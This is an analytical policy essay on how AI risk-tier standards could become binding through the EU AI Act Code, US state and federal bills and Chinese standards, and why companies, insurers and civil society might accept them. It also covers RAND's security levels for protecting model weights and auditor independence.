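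The process was open but didn't require consensus. The experts who drafted the Code could settle disagreements by choosing the wording, which helps explain why they finished in just over nine months while the committee on high-risk systems took years to reach an enquiry. The Commission and the member states' AI Board then assessed the Code as adequate.

Signing the Code changes how a company demonstrates compliance with the Act, but not its legal duties. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. But the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so a signatory could in principle follow every measure and still break the Act.

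The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on tiers. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Meta was still bound by the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, whereas it could have avoided the requirements of a purely voluntary standard by refusing to sign.

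Developers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard covering their obligations is published. Following that standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which is stronger protection than the Code offers. The standard could also set the tier boundaries that the Code leaves to each company. A developer with laxer tiers would then have to change them or persuade the Commission that they were just as safe.

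### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but it doesn't require any particular standard. The framework must also describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous abilities. The statute allows these thresholds to have several tiers.

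A developer could satisfy these provisions with a fairly weak scheme. But the statute also requires the developer to follow whatever it has published, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI's framework adopted an ISO and IEC tier standard, that standard would bind OpenAI in California. OpenAI could end that obligation by changing the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

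*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence and lets public bodies check it, so that later laws can rest on better information. The study treats how much detail company frameworks must include as one of the main choices California still has to make. If the state accepts one vague sentence about standards, it will learn very little about whether companies follow them.

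Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York lawmakers amended their RAISE Act to follow California's text closely, including the duty to explain how a framework incorporates recognised standards. The act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois adds independent audits, which may matter more for tiers than anything in the other two laws. With a common standard, auditors could judge whether a company's promises were adequate as well as whether it kept them.

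Companies are already combining the different rules. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework, with a section on risk tiers, that draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with either and does not recommend it as good practice. Still, a company that can satisfy both sets of rules with one document has a reason to use the same tiers in the EU and California. California may soon require more. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

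### Federal proposals that would have NIST set the scale

Federal law has nothing comparable. President Trump's order of June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The White House finished the framework for these reviews by early August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders didn't know what standards the government was applying. Judges can't treat a framework as evidence of reasonable care, nor can other companies copy it, while it is secret.

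Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would have NIST write the standards. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) calls for measurable, risk-based standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, loss of control and self-improving AI, and NIST would update them regularly. Models with dangerous abilities would face closer review, open models would get specialised standards, and no covered model should reach the public before an independent audit.

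The outline doesn't mention tiers, but NIST could hardly write safeguards "proportionate" to risk without grading the risk somehow. Cantwell chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025, and MeriTalk noted before the election that she could return as chair if Democrats won the Senate. They did, so her outline now has a realistic chance of a hearing.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document from November, calls the lack of a "common measuring stick" the first problem to solve, because without one regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them and courts struggle to decide who is liable. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the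 CDC's biosafety levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the level. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability and penalties. This combination of a reference in law, continuous checking and consequences for concealment would be much more complete than what the EU or any American state has for tiers.

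The schedule is the weakest part. The agencies would have to test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The Energy Department can sort many nuclear facilities by comparing the quantity of each radioactive material on site with a published table, but AI has no equivalent quantity. Real incidents could help to check the lower levels, but none has been severe enough to check the highest. Agencies could probably publish common definitions, provisional thresholds and a first list of safeguards in six months, but they would be unwise to present them as anything firmer.

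The main bills in Congress focus on who examines a model and who can stop it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a fourth, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a fifth bill, from 2025.

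| Bill | Who examines the model or developer | What the developer faces |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Up to $1 million per violation per day, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
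| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | Release generally depends on following its recommendations |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | No release without taking part, and daily fines |

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report on it. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit. The top group, roughly five companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verifier. A small company would therefore have lighter duties than a very large one, even if the small company's model were extremely dangerous and the large company's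 fairly harmless.

Those verifiers would need a tier standard more than anyone. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), they would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Two verifiers could interpret that phrase very differently, and the bill's current version still sets no binding federal safety standards that would prevent this.

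Lori Trahan's November revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the original would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes by the end of the month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Under a federal minimum like this, California could require stricter safeguards for a given tier. It would help if California still used the federal tier definitions, so that companies had to assess each model only once.

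### China's route from committee to regulation

China has a shorter path from a technical committee to an enforceable rule. Its Standardization Law makes national standards either recommended or mandatory, and bans the sale of products and the provision of services that fail a mandatory one. The law reserves mandatory standards mainly for matters such as health, safety and national security, which would include most of the dangers that AI risk tiers cover.

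A recommended standard can become nearly as binding as a mandatory one if a regulator uses it as a checklist. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document that specified how to do the assessment. For example, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable. The document became a recommended national standard that took effect in November 2025. A developer that ignored it would not break any standards law but could have great trouble registering its service.

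Those tests mostly concern illegal or politically sensitive content, discrimination and privacy, so they would not sort models by catastrophic risk. TC260 has also worked on a broader safety framework. The second version, from September 2025, includes principles for grading AI risks by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale of deployment. If the committee turned those principles, or the yellow and red lines from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, into a recommended standard, regulators could require it through registration without waiting for a new law. Because this route is faster, outsiders would have less opportunity to contest a bad threshold.

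### What would let one country accept another's ratings?

If the US, the EU and China each give legal force to their own tiers, a developer may have to have the same model assessed three times. Governments could avoid some of this duplication by recognising each other's assessments, even if they disagree on how much risk to accept. Suppose a British institute estimates that a model adds $40 million a year of ransomware damage. Country A starts its high tier at $100 million and country B at $30 million. Country B can accept the British estimate and still put the model in its own high tier.

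Medicines offer a precedent. American and European regulators agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the agreement started working only in 2017, after each side had examined how the other's inspectors worked. It covers inspections but not drug approvals, which each side still decides for itself.

An AI agreement of the same kind would need four things:

- **Common measures:** both countries use the same definitions, test conditions and way of reporting uncertainty.
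- **Trusted assessors:** each country can observe the other's laboratories and occasionally repeat their tests.
- **Shared evidence:** the receiving country sees enough of the results to apply its own threshold, including some of what stays secret from the public.
- **A way out:** a country can reassess a model after an incident, or suspend recognition of a laboratory that makes serious mistakes.

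Shared evidence would be the hardest to arrange. The United States might show a classified biological test to the United Kingdom, but it is very unlikely to show one to China. Recognition between rival countries may have to start with matters they can discuss openly, such as how to report an incident or how many attempts to give a model in a test.

Many countries could not yet check a foreign rating. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most had the necessary institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report recommends coordinating evaluations so that their evidence can be compared and reviewed. Its contributors include Chinese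 companies, British academics and the British Standards Institution, so the recommendation is some evidence that experts on both sides want common measures, though the report does not represent any government's position.

### Do private rules become law without democratic control?

All of these mechanisms can give legal force to text that no legislature wrote. Even a presumption of conformity, which leaves companies free to choose another method, can make a standard nearly compulsory if proving compliance any other way is slow and expensive. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other civil society groups asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards.

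American courts usually let a private body help run a public scheme as long as a government agency keeps the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. An AI industry authority that could keep a model off the market, with no government agency overseeing it, would be open to the same challenge.

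A common argument is that elected officials stay in control if they set the acceptable risk themselves, have an agency approve each edition of the standard, and let anyone read and challenge it. This is convincing only if the agency can judge what it approves. An agency without its own AI specialists would mostly have to trust the committee that wrote the standard, making its approval a formality. Funding for NIST, CAISI and their foreign counterparts therefore matters as much to democratic control as the wording of a statute.

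The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, welcomes Cantwell's reliance on NIST because NIST's guidance is flexible, frequently revised and usually voluntary. But it warns that making the guidance mandatory would undermine those qualities and could lead to an "FDA for AI". This concern has some merit, since companies may speak less frankly to a body whose drafts can later keep their products off the market. However, NIST's encryption standards are already compulsory for federal agencies, and companies around the world still adopt them by choice.

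### Does law freeze the standard?

A voluntary standard can become outdated once it is written into law, as happened with American limits on workplace chemicals. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals, most of them from a list that a private association of hygienists had published in 1968. The association has kept revising its list. OSHA tried to update hundreds of its own limits at once in 1989, but a court threw out the new rule in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit separately, and most of the old limits are still in force.

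An AI threshold would go out of date much sooner than a limit on solvent fumes, but US federal rules don't allow regulations to refer simply to the latest version of a test. When an agency incorporates a standard by reference, only the edition it approved becomes binding, and a later edition needs a new approval. The European Commission also prefers dated references in harmonised standards, because otherwise their content could change without the Commission checking it. A test annex that a specialist body updates every quarter would therefore need some other legal basis in both the US and the EU.

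One solution is to put the limit and the duty to assess models into law, and let a regulator approve each new test through a short procedure. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposes binding federal standards that the government would develop in repeated cycles, using industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts.

OSHA largely gave up updating its limits because the court required it to justify each one separately, which made the work too laborious. To avoid this, a statute on AI tiers could also state in advance what evidence is enough to replace a test, such as a comparison of the old and new versions on the same models. Companies could still challenge a replacement that did not meet this requirement, but they could not keep an obsolete test in force just by demanding more proof.

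## Why would companies and civil society accept the standard?

Most of the laws that could make an AI tier standard binding are still proposals. Until some of them pass, the standard will spread only if companies want to use it and outsiders take it seriously. The five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024 for protecting AI model weights from theft have already spread without legal force. Leading AI companies and the EU's Code of Practice refer to them, though they have no formal status as a standard.

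### How RAND's security levels work

RAND (2024) defines each level by the attackers that a system should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Example of a defence added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Logging in takes more than a password |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
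| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the servers |
| 5 | The most capable states in the few operations they care about most | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are large. If the hardware lets one megabyte a second leave the servers, a thief needs about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives security staff time to notice the theft.

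The researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry to decide which defences belong at each level. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and asked the experts to score how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence generally belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. For example, if an attack scores 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for ordinary state operations and 5 for the most important ones, the defence against it first appears at level 4. Eight of the 38 methods are out of reach for everyone below that level, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered them.

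The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. On levels 4 and 5, some thought the level 3 defences would stop everybody, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about the limit on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND concluded that no company could yet reach level 5, and described its lists of defences as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

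### Who uses the levels, and how

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns a security level to each capability threshold. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, and level 4 for one that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google invented a "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's level 2. For biological weapons, Google reasons that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is sensible but incomplete, because a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them.

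Anthropic mentions level 4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry. The EU's Code of Practice is looser still. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to report how far their security matches international standards or other guidance, and cites the RAND report as an example.

Researchers have started to build on the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the five levels to the techniques that companies use to improve their models. These are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal one in conversation, which no limit on outgoing data will prevent. A company might therefore reach level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its techniques. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Another group has drafted requirements for that level, starting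 with things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Nevo also helped write both RAND reports, so some of this work comes from the scale's creators and is weak evidence of independent support.

The levels were useful to companies, which by 2024 had promised to protect their models from certain kinds of attacker but had mostly not worked out which defences that would take. They were also easy to adopt, because a company could use the level numbers without adopting the defences RAND listed for them. Google states that it follows RAND's goals for each level, not its lists of measures, and expects its own measures to "evolve substantially". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, criticised that approach for leaving the measures unspecified. Google can fairly reply that RAND never meant its lists to be binding. Even so, two companies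 could both claim level 3 with different defences, and a customer couldn't tell which was safer.

The scale's popularity also doesn't show that a level 4 system would stop the attackers it is meant for. RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and each describes a single operation. If a company's defences stopped 95% of state operations and it faced ten a year, it would still have about a 40% chance of losing its weights within the year. Outsiders might never find out, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scale could therefore stay popular for years even if systems that met it failed to stop these attacks.

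### What companies would gain

Security is probably the easiest safeguard to standardise, because companies want to protect their own property anyway. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with a pathogen mostly protects other people, so a company needs another reason to pay for it.

Customers give companies only part of the reason to accept the standard. A bank that buys an AI model cares whether it leaks account details or produces false information, and may ask for a certificate that covers such problems. But the bank is no more exposed to an engineered pandemic than anyone else, so it has little reason to pay extra for a model in a lower biological risk tier. Business customers are therefore likely to demand security and management standards more than tiers of catastrophic risk.

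Insurers also have less reason to guard against rare disasters than against frequent small harms, because their policies cap payouts. Suppose one model helps with many small frauds and another has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and each adds $100 million a year in expected harm. Suppose also that each developer is liable for all the harm and has a policy that pays out at most $1 billion a year. The insurer should expect to pay $100 million a year for the fraud model but only $100,000 for the disaster model, so it has a thousand times more financial reason to insist on safeguards against fraud.

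Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them exclusions for generative AI. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has instead written its own standard for AI agents and links it to insurance. If other insurers did the same, developers might adopt a standard mainly to get cover, though that standard would probably focus on harms small enough to insure.

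Investors could lose their whole investment in a disaster, but a high tier can delay a product they are counting on. They can also sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety, so a company that tells them it follows a standard has a reason to follow it. Liability to victims gives companies another reason, as long as courts treat following a respected standard as evidence of reasonable care.

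### Waiting for rivals

A company's strongest reason to want a common standard may be that its rivals would have to follow it too. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and level 4 security would cost each of them $300 million a year in slower research. If only one pays, it falls behind, and the public is hardly any safer because thieves can steal the other company's model. If both pay, thieves have to defeat level 4 security to steal either model. Each company might therefore be willing to pay if the other does too.

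Google and Anthropic both tie some of their safety commitments to what other developers do. Google says its recommended security levels would have limited value to society unless every frontier developer applied them. Its framework lets the company accept weaker security if similarly capable public models have weaker security too. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its main competitors are doing the same. It adds that companies under a credible common regime would not need to guard against theft by each other, which would make the regime cheaper to follow.

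Promises like these could leave every company waiting for the others. A common standard with outside checks could end the wait, because an assessor could visit data centres that rival companies cannot inspect themselves. The standard would still need a way to handle a company that refuses to join. Its strictest requirements could take effect only once a set number of leading developers have signed, as with some treaties, so that no company has to adopt them before its rivals.

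Meta would be the obvious company to resist the standard. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, without a public or private body governing them all. Jensen Huang of Nvidia likewise regards AI safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves.

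This position has some merit, because a company usually knows its own product best and a mistake in a common threshold would affect every developer at once. But it works badly for harms that fall on outsiders, and a criminal who can't get help from one company's model can try another's. Meta also accepts some shared commitments. It has published a safety framework and signed the White House accord in September. It seems to object mainly to a common body that could tell it what to do, so it might accept a published test more readily than the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

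### How many companies have signed up?

Companies have a mixed record so far of keeping voluntary promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu among the companies not counted. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

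Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit opened, so the Seoul promise can account for at most nine of the twelve. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. The timing is consistent with that, though all three companies were also under pressure from governments at the time. Whatever the cause, a company can publish a weak framework, as the low scores from Stelling and colleagues showed.

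Companies can go further and get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Amazon's cloud business got one in late 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. European standards bodies have considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands, but ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that they don't intend it to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A certificate will give a company no presumption of conformity, so its value in Europe will mostly be commercial. Some companies paid for one anyway, which suggests that they will accept outside checks on how they manage AI. This is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept a fixed limit on how dangerous a model may be.

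### Accreditation, and who pays the certifier

A certificate's credibility depends on the organisation that issues it. Through accreditation, a separate body confirms that a certifier is competent and impartial. Anthropic's certificate came from Schellman, an audit firm accredited by the American body ANAB. Accreditation bodies like ANAB also review each other, so that a certificate issued in one country can be trusted in another. In 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard that sets out what certifiers of AI management systems need to know and do.

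Accreditation can catch an incompetent certifier, but even a competent one has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it.

The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues measured how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor, in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. For about half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also polluted less, presumably because their owners could no longer count on a favourable report.

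A tier standard could copy most of this design. Developers would pay into a common fund, the standards body would assign the assessors, and a government institute would repeat some of the tests. This would be harder with AI, because only a handful of organisations can assess an advanced model and a second assessor can't check a judgement about loss of control as easily as a smoke reading. But the experiment suggests that who chooses and pays the assessor could affect a model's tier as much as the wording of the standard does.

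### Unions, consumers and researchers on the committees

Civil society groups can try to influence a standard while experts are writing it. EU law recognises European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standard-setting, and the European Commission helps fund their work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, and ANEC represents consumers. They can join the committee that writes the AI Act standards, comment on drafts and give formal opinions, but only national standards bodies can vote on whether to approve a standard.

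In January 2026, the national bodies voted down prEN 18286, a draft on quality management for AI companies. ETUC reports that it failed on both required counts, the number of members in favour and the share of the population they represent. A union that wanted the draft rejected could have helped only by persuading people on the national committees. Since each country has its own committee, that is a lot of work for a small organisation.

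Even following the drafts takes a lot of time. The national bodies sent in 1,288 comments on one draft, prEN 18286. Spending three minutes on each would take more than 64 hours, or over a week and a half of full-time work. ETUC's newsletter for February 2026 covers more than 20 European and international documents, several with deadlines within days of each other. The newsletter is meant to help outsiders keep up, but the drafts are confidential, and people who want details have to ask their national body.

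*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. The group was looking for corporate influence, and consultants don't necessarily share the views of large technology companies. Holding a seat doesn't confer a vote, but members write the text that the national bodies later vote on. When the committee surveyed participants about inclusiveness in spring 2025, 146 of the 195 eligible people replied. That is a good response rate, but the survey probably missed people who never had time to join the committee.

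Researchers can take part through their national bodies or through projects with official links to the committee. An EU-funded project on cybersecurity certification obtained such a link in early 2026. Nonprofits that study catastrophic AI risks don't clearly fit the categories in EU law, so they would probably have to use these routes too. Their participation would matter more for a tier standard than for most AI standards, because few unions or consumer groups have staff who can question a biological threshold.

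The European Commission is another possible ally. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* reports that Commission officials have been exceptionally involved in the working groups, especially on fundamental rights. A consumer group without a vote can take its objections to these officials, who can later refuse to recognise the finished standard. But Hennessy and Mügge warn that such intervention may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standard-setting. Companies might reasonably hesitate to spend years negotiating a text that officials can change at the end.

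### Ratings and protests from outside

Groups that can't vote on a standard can still grade the companies that use it. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts grade leading companies from A to F. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+, while Meta received a D. The institute chose the criteria itself and campaigns for stricter controls on AI, so a company may dismiss a low grade as a difference of opinion. However, the index does much of what a reference standard should, since it applies the same questions to every company and publishes the answers.

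A rating mostly ranks companies against each other, so the top-rated company may still be unsafe. In November 2026, less than a year after Anthropic tied for the top grade, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from people ranging from safety researchers to those who want AI to develop faster.

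Anthropic had defended the change when making it in February. The company said it had hoped its capability thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models had ended up in a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were unclear, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models had already appeared. The company considered defining its higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

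This account is candid, and parts of it support the critics. If a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a promise to pause at that threshold and any assurance that the model is safe are both worth less than they seemed. The two sides also disagree about what a careful company should do when its rivals won't stop, which a tier standard can't settle. But a standard could make the argument more precise, because critics could point to a threshold Anthropic had crossed or a safeguard it lacked, and the company would have to respond.

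### Can one group carry a standard?

Hennessy and Mügge borrow a definition under which rule-makers have authority when the relevant audiences consider their rules "worthy of respect". For a tier standard, those audiences are governments, companies and civil society, and they don't all have to accept it in the same way.

Governments can do the most on their own. American purchasing rules made companies seek Common Criteria certificates whether or not they believed in them. But a government can't put an unreleased model in a tier without the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. A company that resents the standard can also comply with its wording while hiding important information.

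Companies could also keep a standard in use for a time, as they have with RAND's levels, but they could jointly loosen any standard they had adopted together. Anthropic itself thinks the best way to implement its recommendations would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

Civil society has the least power to get a standard adopted on its own. The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993 to certify well-managed forests, gives environmental groups, social groups and businesses equal shares of the vote. Many campaigners supported it, and it became well known. Forest owners who disliked it set up a rival scheme, which now covers a larger area. AI companies could set up a rival in the same way if campaigners produced a tier standard that no government required.

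A tier standard could therefore probably start with governments and most of the leading companies behind it, even if many campaigners were unhappy. It would be harder to sustain if they stayed unhappy, because few voters or judges can check a biological threshold, and many will rely on people outside the industry to tell them whether it is sound. Those people need enough access to the evidence to find the standard's mistakes, and a way to get them corrected, whether or not they endorse it.
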